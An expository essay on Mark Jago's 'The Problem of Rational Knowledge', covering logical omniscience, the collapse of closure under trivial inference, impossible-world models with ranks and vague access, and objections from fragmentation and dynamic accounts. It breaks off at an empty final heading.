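# Mark Jago's "The Problem of Rational Knowledge" and Logical Omniscience

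## The dilemma and what a solution must deliver

Epistemic logic studies knowledge and belief. Its standard models describe reasoners who know every logical consequence of what they know, and so every logical truth. Logicians call this property logical omniscience, and no real reasoner has it. A student, for example, can know the axioms of arithmetic and have no idea whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. The natural repair is to let the modelled reasoner miss some consequences. In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, the philosopher Mark Jago (2013) argues that this is difficult because a rational person apparently cannot miss an obvious consequence of what she knows, and a series of obvious steps leads to all the other consequences.

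### Knowledge as truth in every open world

The standard models go back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Hintikka represents a state of knowledge by the possibilities it leaves open. Later writers call these possible worlds, which are complete and logically consistent ways things might be. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, gives the example of someone who has not looked outside. For all she knows, it could be raining or dry. When she sees rain at the window, she rules out the worlds where it is dry. The worlds her knowledge does not rule out are the accessible ones, and she knows that A if and only if A is true in every accessible world.

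Omniscience follows in three lines:

1. The agent knows A, so A is true in every world accessible to her.
2. B follows logically from A, and every world obeys the laws of logic, so B is true wherever A is.
3. B is therefore true in every world accessible to her, and she knows B.

The same reasoning works for any number of premises. It also covers logical truths, which are true in all worlds, so she knows them before learning anything. In both cases, the length of the proof makes no difference.

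Hintikka noticed this and at first defended it. Suppose someone says she does not know whether q, although an argument she would accept shows that q follows from things she does know. Hintikka called her position "indefensible", and the logic is meant to identify positions that are indefensible in this sense. Jago's 2006 paper gives counterexamples. Some sentences are too long for any physical being to parse, and an intuitionist, who rejects certain classical principles, would refuse some classical arguments. In Hintikka's logic, both reasoners still know the conclusion. If the defence requires only that a proof exist, and not that the agent would accept it, then it just restates the disputed principle that she knows whatever is provable from what she knows. The logic may still describe an ideal reasoner, or the information that a real reasoner's knowledge carries, and this is harmless for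 many purposes in computer science, but it leaves ordinary knowledge without a model.

### The dilemma

Jago sets up the problem without using possible worlds, which might seem to be its source. He knows that if it is warm this afternoon the washing will dry, and he knows that it is warm this afternoon. Asked whether he knows that the washing will dry, he answers "Of course!" So knowledge seems to be closed under modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and "if A then B" to B. This means that whatever follows from known things by that rule is also known.

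If that is right, the meaning of "if … then" is presumably part of the reason. But "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers also have basic rules, which are related to the meanings of those words just as modus ponens is related to the meaning of "if … then". So if meaning closes knowledge under one basic rule, it closes knowledge under all of them. Together the rules are complete for first-order logic, so any conclusion that follows from some premises can be derived from them in finitely many steps, each applying a single rule to earlier lines.

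The agent knows the premises of such a derivation. If she knows every line so far, she also knows the next, because it follows from lines she knows by one basic rule. By induction, she knows the last line, even if it is the millionth. (The induction is simplest in a system where every line is a premise, a simple axiom or the result of modus ponens.) So if her knowledge is closed under each basic rule, it is closed under logical consequence.

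The argument also works in reverse. If there is a consequence she does not know, some line of the derivation must be the first she does not know, and she knows the lines that yield it. She has therefore missed a trivial consequence, one that a very short proof would give her. Jago calls this an epistemic oversight. Everyone who is not logically omniscient commits some. Yet it sounds like a charge of irrationality to say of an attentive adult, "She knows it is warm, she knows that if it is warm the washing will dry, and she does not know that the washing will dry."

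The argument needs only rules and derivations, so changing the semantics will not avoid it. In support of the first half of the dilemma, Jago argues that someone who knows that it is sunny and knows that Billy Bragg is on the stereo learns nothing new from the conjunction, so she must have known it already. But mathematicians learned that Fermat's Last Theorem is true through a long enough chain of such steps.

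The step from meaning to closure is the most open to challenge. Understanding "if" might oblige a person to accept the conclusion once she considers it, without guaranteeing that she already knows it. Jago ultimately denies that knowledge is closed under trivial consequence, but he has difficulty explaining why the denial sounds absurd in every particular case.

Ho Ngoc Duc, a logician at Leipzig, had described a related dilemma about the design of logics almost twenty years earlier, in *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance on a dilemma of epistemic logic* (1995). Most attempts to avoid omniscience weaken the axioms, and Duc objected that the weakened systems lose much of what people mean by knowledge. In the section *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance* of a later thesis, Duc wrote that many of the weak logics have room for "complete idiots", agents who cannot draw even the most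 elementary inference. A compromise would keep only the obvious inferences, but Duc found no good criterion of obviousness. The number of steps in a proof, for instance, depends on the proof system. By Jago's argument, even a perfect criterion would not help if the basic rules counted as obvious, because closure under the obvious inferences would then bring in all the others.

Duc's own proposal was to replace closure with activity, so that an agent who knows the premises of a rule will know the conclusion if she thinks hard enough. Duc argues in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* that nobody can require her to know the conclusion until she performs the inference, however obvious it seems.

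### Could she simply not have thought of it?

That suggests a quick escape from Jago's dilemma. Someone writing out a proof from premises she believes might let her mind wander and never consider whether the next line, A, is true, even though she could easily infer it. She does not believe A, so she does not know it, but letting her mind wander is not irrational.

Jago replies that this works only for explicit belief, which consists in having a particular sentence in mind or stored in memory. The ordinary notion of belief is much broader. A person making plans for next week relies on the world not ending before then, and on not being abducted by aliens or drafted for a foreign war. She has considered none of this, but she believes it implicitly, and by any reasonable standard she knows it. Jago proposes to test for implicit belief by whether she would say yes if asked, provided she was sincere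 and attentive. Someone who has inferred A and has inferred B, but has never put the two together, would say yes to "A and B".

(The word "implicit" is a trap here. Duc, like many logicians, uses "implicit knowledge" for everything that follows from what an agent explicitly knows. Jago's implicit beliefs are a much smaller class.)

Jago concedes that the test is fallible. One reason to distrust it is that the question may prompt the agent to make a small inference, so that her "yes" reports a belief she did not have a second earlier. But the same suspicion would apply to her answer about the aliens, and hardly anyone will say that she had no view about those until she was asked. The test seems sound enough for conclusions one step away, whereas for the conclusion of a hundred-line proof she will need time and paper to work out an answer. The test therefore supports both halves of the dilemma,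 but it does not show where ready answers stop being evidence of prior belief.

Appealing to inattention therefore solves the problem for explicit belief, and a theorist who wants only that notion needs nothing beyond Duc's account. But it doesn't explain the knowledge that people rely on when they plan, usually without bringing it to mind.

### Could her mind be divided?

David Lewis offered a different picture in 1982, using his own beliefs as the example. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never believed the conjunction of the three. Lewis said his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that were active on different occasions. One fragment included the first and third claims, and another included the second and third. Robert Stalnaker gave a similar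 account in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, treating each fragment as a set of dispositions to act that operate in one kind of situation. On this approach, a person believes A when A is true according to at least one fragment. She can therefore believe A and believe B without believing "A and B", because A and B may be true according to different fragments while no single fragment makes both true.

Jago accepts that such cases are common and that this is a reasonable way to model them, but he denies that every missed consequence is one of them. A reasoner attempting a difficult derivation, for example, may have all her premises written on the page in front of her and be considering them together, in one frame of mind. If the premises share a fragment, the theory implies that she already believes everything that follows from them. If the theory instead puts them in different fragments, it separates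 premises that she is plainly considering together. Supposing that she must first conjoin the premises does not help, because the theory then implies that she believes every theorem as soon as she has taken that trivial step. Real reasoners can conjoin premises easily and still find the theorems hard to derive.

This objection leaves out part of Stalnaker's view. He holds that a person who seems not to know a logical truth lacks information about words, namely that a certain string of symbols expresses a truth. He saw that this was not enough by itself, because someone may know that each axiom of a system expresses a truth and that the rules lead from truths to truths. If her knowledge is closed, she then knows of every theorem that it expresses a truth. So Stalnaker adds the idea that the mind is divided into fragments. The reasoner at her desk may have the premises in one fragment and some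 of the logical information in another.

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, grant both parts of this strategy for the sake of argument and show that omniscience returns within fragments. If an agent understands certain premise sentences, knows them to be true, and knows the rules needed to derive a sentence C from them, all within one fragment, then she knows C in that fragment. For example, suppose that in every world the fragment leaves open, "it rains" and "if it rains, then AC Milan's game will be canceled" express truths, and modus ponens leads from truths to truths. Worlds are logically closed, so "AC Milan's game will be canceled" also expresses a truth in all of them. The same reasoning applies to each further line of a derivation. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to yield very complex theorems.

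Bjerring and Tang consider two ways out. A defender could divide the mind into fragments so small that none contains even a couple of premises and rules together. This blocks the result but destroys logical competence, the ability to draw at least the trivial consequences of what one believes. Nothing would then guarantee that a person who accepts "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" will accept that there are many fountains in Rome. Or the defender could say that the agent knows modus ponens as a general schema but fails to recognise a particular case of it. People do fail in this way when they have not grasped a formula's structure, but by hypothesis this agent understands the sentences. Bjerring and Tang make the same objection to the decision theory for divided minds that Elga and Rayo built on Stalnaker's idea in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*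 (2021).

Onofri (2026) reports in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* that Daniel Greco and Stalnaker both defended the strategy in 2021, maintaining that knowledge about sentences and rules is itself fragmented. Their position is consistent, but it would be more convincing if it explained why the rules should become separated from the premises in long proofs but not in short ones. Zeynep Soysal, whom Onofri quotes, makes the point with the example of a chess player, who does not stop knowing the rules or the position while she looks for a winning move. Stalnaker also allows that fragmentation is only one of several reasons why information may be out of reach, and he attributes the failure of omniscience to limits on computation. That is plausible, but it leaves some other theory to explain the case of the reasoner at her desk.

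Onofri sees a problem even in the case that made the theory attractive. The fragment in which Nassau Street runs east–west and the railroad runs parallel to it entails that the railroad does not run north–south. On the theory, Lewis should therefore act on that belief in some situations, but he need not. Someone in his position might never draw the conclusion, and so might set off north or south along the track on every occasion.

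Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, is more sympathetic to fragments but still calls them a crude simplification. People can typically combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight, and the fragment models Schwarz knows of do not account for that. Schwarz's example is a weak chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves. Explaining the checkmate would tell the player nothing new, so Schwarz describes the fault as one of access rather than ignorance. If that is right, Jago's problem returns as a problem about access, because one further trivial step never seems enough to put accessible information out of reach.

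### Four requirements

These failures indicate what a model of a rational but limited reasoner has to do.

1. It must avoid logical omniscience, including the local kind that Bjerring and Tang found inside fragments.
2. It must preserve logical competence. By the collapse argument, competence cannot consist in closure under the basic rules, so the model has to find something weaker that still separates a limited reasoner from a hopeless one.
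3. It must explain why closure under trivial steps looks true, given that it is false.
4. It must not get these results by stipulation.

Duc's thesis already included the first two requirements, and Jago's way of posing the problem adds the third. A logic in which agents know only what they have inferred can satisfy the first requirement, and arguably the second, without explaining why nobody can point to an oversight without seeming to accuse someone of irrationality.

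The fourth concerns method. A logician could take any model that avoids omniscience and add a clause ruling out the problem cases. Jago compares the result to broken furniture held together with tape, ugly and likely to break again. He wants the link between trivial inference and knowledge to follow from components that are independently justified. His two components are worlds whose contradictions are too deep to detect easily and a comparison between "knows" and vague words such as "greedy".

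## Building Jago's model step by step

### One more sweet

The comparison with "greedy" comes first because it determines what the model has to prove. When guests at a party help themselves to a box of sweets, taking three is not greedy, but taking a thousand is. One extra sweet never seems to make the difference, so it seems plausible that if taking n sweets is not greedy, taking n + 1 is not greedy either. Principles of this kind, which say that one more makes no difference, are called tolerance principles. Applying this one 997 times, starting from three, leads to the conclusion that taking a thousand sweets is not greedy, which is the sorites paradox.

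Jago argues that the principle must fail for some number on any theory of vagueness. Whether borderline claims are false, partly true or neither true nor false, there is a last number for which "that was greedy" falls short of full truth. But nobody can find out which number it is. If people had used the word slightly differently, the number would have been different, and no one could have detected the change. Anyone who names a number implies that she has evidence for it, which she cannot have, so she should not assert it even if she happens to be right. The principle seems true because nobody can properly assert a counterexample.

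A long proof resembles the row of sweets, and an epistemic oversight corresponds to the sweet that makes a guest greedy. Jago claims that every oversight is a borderline case. A claim is determinate if it is true wherever one draws the vague boundary. If an agent determinately knows some premises, it is never determinate that she fails to know a trivial consequence of them. It is determinate that she commits some oversight, since she is determinately not omniscient, but no particular oversight is determinate.

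In *Simple Semantics for Logics of Indeterminate Epistemic Closure*, Caret explains why the paradox is then tempting. It is true that her knowledge does not determinately fail at this step, but people mistake this for the similar-sounding claim that it determinately does not fail there. Applied to every step, the second claim implies that she is omniscient.

The model has to connect "knows" and "trivial", because the thesis doesn't follow merely from both words being vague. "Tall" and "rich" are both vague, but their boundaries are unrelated. If the boundaries of "knows" and "trivial" were also unrelated, a clearly trivial step could lead from clear knowledge to clear ignorance.

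### Impossible, but not blatantly

Someone who does not know whether a supposed theorem of analysis is true leaves both outcomes open, and one of them is mathematically impossible. So some of the worlds accessible to her must be impossible worlds, which break the laws of logic. But she does rule out some impossibilities, such as a number being its own successor.

David Lewis described the difficulty in a letter to Graham Priest, published in 2004. Priest defends paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. Lewis thought this logic dealt with "blatantly impossible situations", whereas he was reasoning about subtly impossible ones. He saw many uses for impossible worlds, but they all seemed to need a distinction between the subtle and the blatant, a distinction he said was "just what I don't understand".

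Jago agrees that paraconsistent worlds don't help. When such a world is inconsistent, it makes some sentence both true and false, which no rational agent takes to be possible. In *Are Impossible Worlds Trivial?*, Jago adds that these worlds treat the logical words unequally. They break modus ponens but obey the rules for "and", although modus ponens is part of the meaning of "if" in the same way that those rules are part of the meaning of "and". He therefore counts any set of sentences as a world, without requiring it to obey any rule of inference. The hard part is saying which of these worlds a rational agent could have access to.

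Many of the worlds in Jago's model are partial, meaning that they leave some sentences neither true nor false. Bjerring's theorem in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* shows that Jago needs partial worlds. The theorem concerns an inconsistent world that makes either A or "not A" true for every sentence A. Its proof treats "not" and "if … then" as basic and defines the other connectives from them.

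1. Suppose the world respected the truth tables. It would make "not A" true exactly when it did not make A true, and "if A then B" true exactly when it did not make A true or did make B true. Its simplest sentences would then give an ordinary assignment of truth values on which everything in the world comes out true, and the world would be consistent.
2. The world is inconsistent, so it breaks a truth table somewhere.
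3. It therefore contains one of a few simple clashes: A with "not A"; A and "if A then B" with "not B"; or the negation of "if A then B" with "not A" or with B.
4. Each clash is an explicit contradiction already or yields one in a single step.

This is the collapse argument again, applied to truth at a world instead of knowledge. Suppose a world makes the premises of a long proof true and the theorem false, and makes every line in between either true or false. Then the first false line follows from true ones in one step, so the world is blatantly impossible. If every world settles the truth of every sentence, a modeller must therefore either allow only consistent worlds, which makes agents logically omniscient, or allow blatantly impossible ones too, which makes agents logically incompetent.

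A partial world escapes by leaving the middle of the proof unsettled. But some partial worlds seem to contain too little. The complaint comes from Bjerring, in *Problems in Epistemic Space*, and its target is an earlier model. Jago (2009), in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, had ranked worlds by the number of inferences needed to reach a basic falsehood such as "0 = 1". Consider a world that makes "A and B" true and settles nothing else. No contradiction follows from it, yet any competent reasoner can see that A should be true there too. Bjerring argues that the modeller is stuck with a bad choice:

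- Suppose agents can reject a world for leaving unsettled something that they could prove from it in one step. Then the line-by-line argument returns. Any world that omits a consequence of its truths omits a first line of some proof, so agents can reject it, and only logically closed worlds survive.
- Suppose agents cannot reject such worlds. Then "if A then A" is not true in every accessible world, and supposedly competent agents do not know it.

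In the 2013 paper, Jago keeps these worlds and tries to explain why they look defective. If someone describes a scenario in which it is windy and snowing, it seems obvious that it is snowing in that scenario. His explanation is that a description conveys only what is determinate about the scenario, and it is never determinate that the scenario is one that leaves "it is snowing" unsettled. Jago thinks the indeterminacy in novels and daydreams is probably in what a scenario represents, but for knowledge he locates it in which scenarios the agent has access to. This concedes part of the objection, because Bjerring wanted a guarantee that agents know "if A then A", and in Jago's model they can fail to know it, though never determinately.

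### Counting the steps to a contradiction

Jago's model requires a measure of how deeply a world's contradictions are hidden. Jago treats a world as a pair of sets, the sentences it makes true and the sentences it makes false. A sentence may be in both sets or neither. He then reads the pair as a sequent, with the true sentences to the left of the sign ⊢ and the false ones to the right. A sequent claims that the sentences on the left cannot all be true while those on the right are all false, so if the sequent has a proof, the world is impossible.

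The proof is a tree with the world at its root. Each rule unpacks one logical word and adds one or two further nodes, and a branch is finished when some sentence is on both sides. The rank of a world is the number of nodes in its smallest proof, or ω (infinity) if it has none. The rules come from a system of Stephen Kleene's called G4. Jago chose it because each rule reflects the meaning of a logical word and none merely rearranges sentences. That gives him some answer to Duc's complaint that step counts depend on the proof system, since he has a reason for preferring this one. (Caret's version counts the lines of an ordinary derivation instead.)

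To find the count for an inference, start with a world that makes its premises true and its conclusion false:

- **"A and B", so A.** Unpacking "A and B" puts A on the true side, and A is already on the false side. With the root, that makes 2 nodes.
- **Modus ponens.** "If A then B" and A are true, and B is false. The conditional can be true because A is false or because B is true, so the tree forks, and both branches end at once. That makes 3.
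- **Disjunctive syllogism.** "A or B" and "not A" are true, and B is false. The tree forks into A true and B true. The B branch ends at once, while the A branch needs one more node to turn "not A" true into A false. That makes 4.
- **Modus tollens.** "If A then B" and "not B" are true, and "not A" is false. The tree forks as for modus ponens, but each branch needs one more node to unpack a negation. That makes 5.

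Deriving "not A or not B" from "not (A and B)", one of De Morgan's laws, takes 7 nodes. Bjerring's theorem can also be stated in terms of this count. In propositional logic, showing that a world violates a truth table takes at most 3 nodes, so an inconsistent world that settles every sentence never has a rank above 3, no matter how hard the theorem it makes false.

The worlds with rank above some threshold n are the epistemic scenarios, those that a rational agent could take to be possible. No value of n is the correct one, and Jago compares this to the lack of an exact height at which someone becomes tall. He doesn't need to choose a value, because the results below hold for every n.

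A conclusion is a trivial consequence of some premises, at threshold n, if no world of rank above n makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Equivalently, the sequent from the premises to the conclusion has a proof of at most n nodes, because adding sentences to a world never lengthens the proof. The definition requires only that the conclusion not be false, since across partial worlds the only inference that preserves truth is repeating a premise.

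Triviality in this sense is not transitive. Suppose the threshold is 2 nodes, and ∧ means "and". The inferences from p∧(q∧r) to q∧r and from q∧r to r each take 2 nodes, so both are trivial. Going directly from p∧(q∧r) to r is not trivial, because it requires unpacking two conjunctions, which takes 3 nodes. The model thus accommodates both halves of the dilemma by making each step trivial without requiring the whole inference to be trivial.

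The April 2013 draft of the paper contains some slips that matter to anyone rebuilding the model. Its general example of the failure to chain uses a nested conjunction of n sentences, but reaching the last sentence takes only n nodes, so the example needs n + 1 sentences. The draft also sometimes admits worlds of rank "at least n" and sometimes only those of rank above n. At threshold 2, "at least" would admit a world that makes "A and B" true and A false, even though the step from "A and B" to A counts as trivial. The main theorem would then have counterexamples. The formal definition of trivial consequence, taken literally, covers only possible worlds. No possible world makes the premises of a valid argument true and its conclusion false, so every valid argument would count as trivial, however long its proof. Jago's proofs use impossible worlds here, which is clearly what he intended.

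### Vague access

With the threshold fixed, what remains vague is which scenarios the agent's knowledge leaves open. The model gives her one sharp set of accessible worlds, the base set, and generates alternatives to it. For each sentence A there is an A-variant:

- If some accessible world makes A false, the A-variant is the same as the base set.
- If none does, the A-variant drops the impossible worlds that leave A unsettled. It keeps the impossible worlds that make A true, and it keeps every possible world.

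The agent knows something if it is true throughout the base set. She knows it determinately if it is also true throughout every variant. The formal language has an operator △, read "it is determinate that", which requires a claim to be true on the base set and all its variants. A claim is indeterminate when neither it nor its negation is determinate.

The draft should also require that the actual world be accessible. Otherwise the base set might contain only impossible worlds that leave A unsettled, and the A-variant would be empty. Every sentence is trivially true at all worlds in an empty set, so on that variant the agent would know every sentence, even absurd ones, and none of her ignorance could be determinate. The condition prevents this because variants never drop possible worlds. It also ensures that whatever she knows is true.

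The main theorem says that if A is a trivial consequence of premises she determinately knows, then she does not determinately fail to know A. For sentences that do not themselves mention knowledge, the proof is short:

1. She knows the premises, so they are true in every accessible world.
2. Every world in the model has a rank above n, and A is a trivial consequence of the premises at n. So no accessible world makes A false.
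3. The A-variant therefore drops the impossible worlds that leave A unsettled. In the impossible worlds that remain, A is true. In the possible worlds, A is true because it follows logically from the premises.
4. So on the A-variant she knows A, and if she fails to know A on the base set, the failure is not determinate.

The theorem also covers logical truths, which can be proved without premises. Proving "A or not A" takes 3 nodes, so if the threshold is 3 or more, nobody determinately fails to know it.

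Jago designed the variants to remove whatever keeps the agent from knowing A, so step 3 comes close to stipulation. Step 2 does not, because it depends on rank, which he defined without mentioning knowledge. Without step 2, nothing would guarantee that the variant changes anything.

The theorem assumes that the agent determinately knows the premises, but it shows only that she is not determinately ignorant of the conclusion. So we cannot always apply it again to the next line of a proof, because she may not determinately know the line just reached.

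The variants only remove worlds, and removing worlds cannot make a sentence untrue in those that remain. So whatever ordinary facts she knows on the base set, she knows determinately, which the comparison with sweets does not suggest. In every borderline case, then, she strictly speaking does not know, though nobody may say so. Jago mentions that one could instead count as true only what holds on all the alternatives, and that the theorem would still hold. On that approach, there would be no hidden fact that she is ignorant in the borderline cases.

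### A small model

In this example, the threshold is 2 and the agent has two accessible worlds. One is the actual world, where p, q and r are all true. The other is an impossible world, u, where p∧(q∧r) is true, r is false and everything else is unsettled. Its rank is 3, so it counts as a scenario.

She determinately knows p∧(q∧r), which is true in both worlds. She does not know q∧r on the base set, because it is neither true nor false at u. But since q∧r is not false in either world, the (q∧r)-variant drops u. Only the actual world remains, and q∧r is true there. It is therefore indeterminate whether she knows q∧r, as the theorem requires.

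She is not determinately ignorant of r, though one would hope she was, since r is not a trivial consequence of what she knows. The (q∧r)-variant drops u, the only world where r is false, so on that variant she knows r as well. In fact, she knows every truth on that variant, so in this model she is never determinately ignorant of a truth.

For her to be determinately ignorant of r, some accessible world must make r false, or the r-variant would give her knowledge of r. Every other variant must also keep at least one world in which r isn't true. No single impossible world can meet both requirements here. It would have to settle q∧r, or the (q∧r)-variant would drop it. But if it makes q∧r true while r is false, or makes q∧r false while p∧(q∧r) is true, its rank is 2 and the threshold excludes it.

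A third world, v, solves the problem. It agrees with the actual world about every sentence except r, which it leaves unsettled. It contains no contradiction, so its rank is ω.

| | Actual world | u | v | Her knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p∧(q∧r) | true | true | true | determinate |
| q∧r | true | unsettled | true | indeterminate |
| r | true | false | unsettled | determinately absent |

No variant drops v. The r-variant changes nothing, because u makes r false, and every other variant keeps v, because v agrees with the actual world on every sentence except r. So there is always an accessible world where r is not true. The (q∧r)-variant still drops u, and q∧r is true in both remaining worlds, so her knowledge of q∧r is still indeterminate.

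The model now runs from clear knowledge through a borderline case to clear ignorance, like the row of sweets. Jago's definitions permit this pattern but do not guarantee it, so the modeller has to supply a suitable v. This v makes q∧r true while leaving r unsettled, and Bjerring called worlds of this sort defective. The example needs such a world because r is true in every possible world that the (q∧r)-variant keeps. The impossible worlds it keeps all make q∧r true, and the threshold rules out any that also make r false.

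## Objections, repairs and rival models

### Working it out when asked

Jago's agent never clearly misses a trivial consequence, because every such miss is a borderline case. Bjerring and Skipper argue in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that an agent can clearly fail to believe a trivial consequence and still be logically competent, as long as she can infer it when it matters. Suppose someone believes that she should wear a winter jacket in heavy snow, and sees heavy snow as she leaves the house. If she can immediately infer that she should wear the jacket, she will take it, whether or not she believed this a minute earlier.

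To model this ability, Bjerring and Skipper choose a set of inference rules and a number n, the number of steps the agent can perform easily. A consequence of her beliefs is trivial for her if she can reach it by applying the rules at most n times. Their logic has the usual formula Bq, which means "she believes q", and adds ⟨n⟩Bq, which means "she believes q after some n steps of reasoning".

Belief is still truth in every accessible world, and any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences counts as an impossible world. The agent reasons by replacing each accessible impossible world with one that keeps everything true there and may add sentences that follow within n steps. For example, if only "if p then q" and "not q" are true in a world, one step of modus tollens can add "not p". Possible worlds are not replaced, since they already contain all their consequences. The formula ⟨n⟩Bq is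 true if some choice of replacements makes q true in every accessible world.

Their main theorem is that the numbers of steps add up. Suppose q follows from some premises within n steps, and the agent can come to believe the premises after m₁, m₂, …, mₖ steps. Then she can come to believe q after m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ + n steps. If she can reach p in 1 step and "if p then q" in 2, modus ponens takes 1 more, so she can reach q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The collapse argument assumed that an agent who knows one line of a proof already knows the next. Here each line takes further steps, so an agent who can easily manage three steps has no easy way to reach the end of a hundred-line proof.

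The definitions let an agent infer too much. Suppose she has two accessible worlds. In one, the only true sentences are "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off". In the other, the only true sentences are "the pitch is frozen" and "if the pitch is frozen, the match is off". No sentence is true in both worlds, so she believes nothing. But one step of modus ponens in each world adds "the match is off", so the model implies that she can come to believe this in a single step from no beliefs. Requiring the same derivation to work in every world would prevent this, but then what she can infer would depend only on which sentences she believes, and the worlds would contribute nothing.

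### Five objections to indeterminacy

Bjerring and Skipper raise five objections to Jago's indeterminacy. The first is that it is dispensable if competence is an ability to infer. They also say that it lacks independent motivation. Jago supports it by comparing a long proof to a sorites series, since in both cases nobody can say where the change comes. Bjerring and Skipper reply that a person who doesn't already accept the indeterminacy has no reason to grant this about proofs, and could point to the line where the agent's knowledge ends.

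This seems too quick, because Jago's explanation is not the only one available. Any theory has to explain why it sounds absurd to say that an attentive adult knows both premises about the washing but not the conclusion. On the dynamic account, listeners may take the remark to mean that she couldn't answer the question, which would be false. The way people talk doesn't obviously favour either explanation.

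The third objection is a counterexample involving a simple artificial agent. The agent believes only p₁, p₁→p₂, p₂→p₃ and so on up to pₖ₋₁→pₖ, where → means "if … then", and it can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂. Since the agent is not omniscient, the collapse argument implies that it fails to believe some trivial consequence, which must be p₂. It therefore determinately fails to believe p₂, which Jago's thesis rules out.

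This is correct for explicit belief, but Jago's thesis concerns implicit belief, which he tests by what the agent would say if asked. If asked about p₂, this agent applies modus ponens once and says yes. By that test it already believed p₂, so it was wrong to describe the agent as believing only the listed sentences.

This only moves Jago's problem from p₂ to p₃. If the agent believes p₂, then p₃ is also a trivial consequence of its beliefs. To answer yes about p₃, the agent would need to apply modus ponens twice, which it can't do. So, by the test, it now has a clear oversight at p₃.

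Jago does better to reply that the test is not decisive, and that it is borderline whether the agent already believed an answer it reached by one small inference. The agent then clearly believes p₁, is a borderline believer of p₂ and clearly doesn't believe p₃. The small model with p∧(q∧r) has the same pattern. Jago's thesis permits it, because the thesis would rule out a clear failure to believe p₃ only if the agent clearly believed p₂. The agent's designer knows exactly which inferences it can make, but this may not settle whether it believes p₂, just as knowing a man's height to the millimetre may not settle whether he is tall. The example refutes Jago only if "believes" has a sharp boundary when applied to such a machine.

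Bjerring and Skipper's fourth objection is that indeterminacy doesn't explain competent answers. Suppose a more capable agent's beliefs have m trivial consequences, and she says yes to each when asked. She didn't believe all of them beforehand, so prior belief can't explain every yes. In the dynamic model, she infers the missing answers when the questions come. Jago's thesis implies only that nobody may say which consequences she didn't already believe. This is a gap in Jago's model, which contains no account of reasoning. But he could accept that people make small inferences when questioned and still hold that it is borderline which of their answers they already believed.

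The last objection concerns the same interview. Each yes gives a listener some justification for saying that the agent believes that answer, so by the end the listener seems justified in saying that the agent believes all m. But the listener also knows that there is at least one the agent doesn't believe. Bjerring and Skipper conclude that Jago must say the justification for one of the answers disappears during the questioning, and he doesn't explain how.

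A similar puzzle arises for an author who has good evidence for each sentence in a book and also good evidence that the book contains a mistake. Part of the tension in Jago's case also goes away if the questions produce some of the agent's beliefs. She may then believe all m answers by the end and miss only their further consequences. But Jago treats a ready yes as evidence of what she believed before the question. He still has to explain why this evidence is good for each answer separately but not for all of them together.

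### Belief as a quick answer

Ordinary usage also counts against the dynamic account. Bjerring and Skipper describe someone who believes that it is raining, and that it rains only if the streets are wet. When asked whether the streets are wet, she immediately says yes. Most people would say that she already believed this before she was asked, but in the dynamic model she may only have been in a position to come to believe it.

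The algorithmic approach to belief follows ordinary usage and counts what a person can easily compute as something she already believes. Someone who can add 2 to any number ending in 2 may never have thought about 19,822, but if asked for 19,822 + 2, she will say 19,824 at once. On this approach, she knew the answer before she was asked. She may also know that her school has 6,299 students, and order the right number of books, without knowing that 6,299 is prime, because she has no quick method for checking.

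Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal hold in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* that to believe something is to be disposed to use an algorithm that makes one act on that information in normal circumstances. The algorithm usually has to be fast. This account explains why certain beliefs tend to occur together even though no rule of closure holds. People who believe that 294 is divisible by 6 typically also believe that it is divisible by 2, because the usual check for 6 includes a check for 2. Someone who has only memorised the multiples of 6 might lack the second belief.

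The idea can also take the form of an impossible-worlds model. Given a short time limit, perhaps a few seconds, a world is accessible if it makes true every sentence the agent would say yes to within the limit and no sentence she would say no to within it. Since there are impossible worlds for all incomplete sets of sentences, one accessible world makes true exactly the sentences that get a yes within the limit, so she believes those and no others. Knowledge also requires the answers to be correct.

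Limiting the time an agent has to answer avoids the collapse because answering times add up, as steps do in the dynamic model. An agent may need nearly all the allowed time to answer yes to A, and nearly all of it again to answer yes to B. Answering yes to "A and B" then takes longer than the limit, so she believes each conjunct without believing the conjunction. If the limit is sharp, this is a clear epistemic oversight of the kind Jago says nobody can have.

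Nobody thinks there is a sharp limit on how quickly an agent must answer for the answer to count as a belief. A couple of seconds is short enough and three hours is too long, with unclear cases in between. Suppose answers within two seconds clearly count as beliefs, and answers that take more than five seconds clearly don't. If an agent needs at most two seconds for A, two for B and one more to combine them, she will answer "A and B" within five. So she can't clearly believe both conjuncts while clearly failing to believe the conjunction. For this kind of inference, Jago's thesis follows from the width of the borderline zone alone. But if the zone runs only from two to three seconds, the thesis fails, because a five-second answer is clearly too slow. Whether clear oversights exist therefore depends on how vague "easily" is and how long people take to answer.

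Measuring time also exposes a weakness in counting steps. A person may remember the result of a very long proof and answer instantly, or struggle to find a two-step proof among all the steps she could take. Bjerring and Skipper's formula is true if some short chain of reasoning leads to q, whether or not she would find it. The same complaint applies to Jago's ranks, which measure the size of the smallest proof that a world is contradictory but not how hard that proof is to find.

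The algorithmic approach still needs an account of logical competence, since an agent whose algorithm never outputs "yes" would satisfy the definitions. One option is to require that a competent agent eventually accept whatever the basic rules yield from sentences she accepts, and that she never accept both a sentence and its negation. But this excludes everyone whose beliefs contain a hidden contradiction, since the rules would eventually lead them to accept both. Gottlob Frege was surely a competent logician, yet his axioms for arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent. A better requirement would let the agent revise her earlier answers when she discovers a contradiction, which means modelling how her algorithm changes.

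### Indeterminacy without impossible worlds

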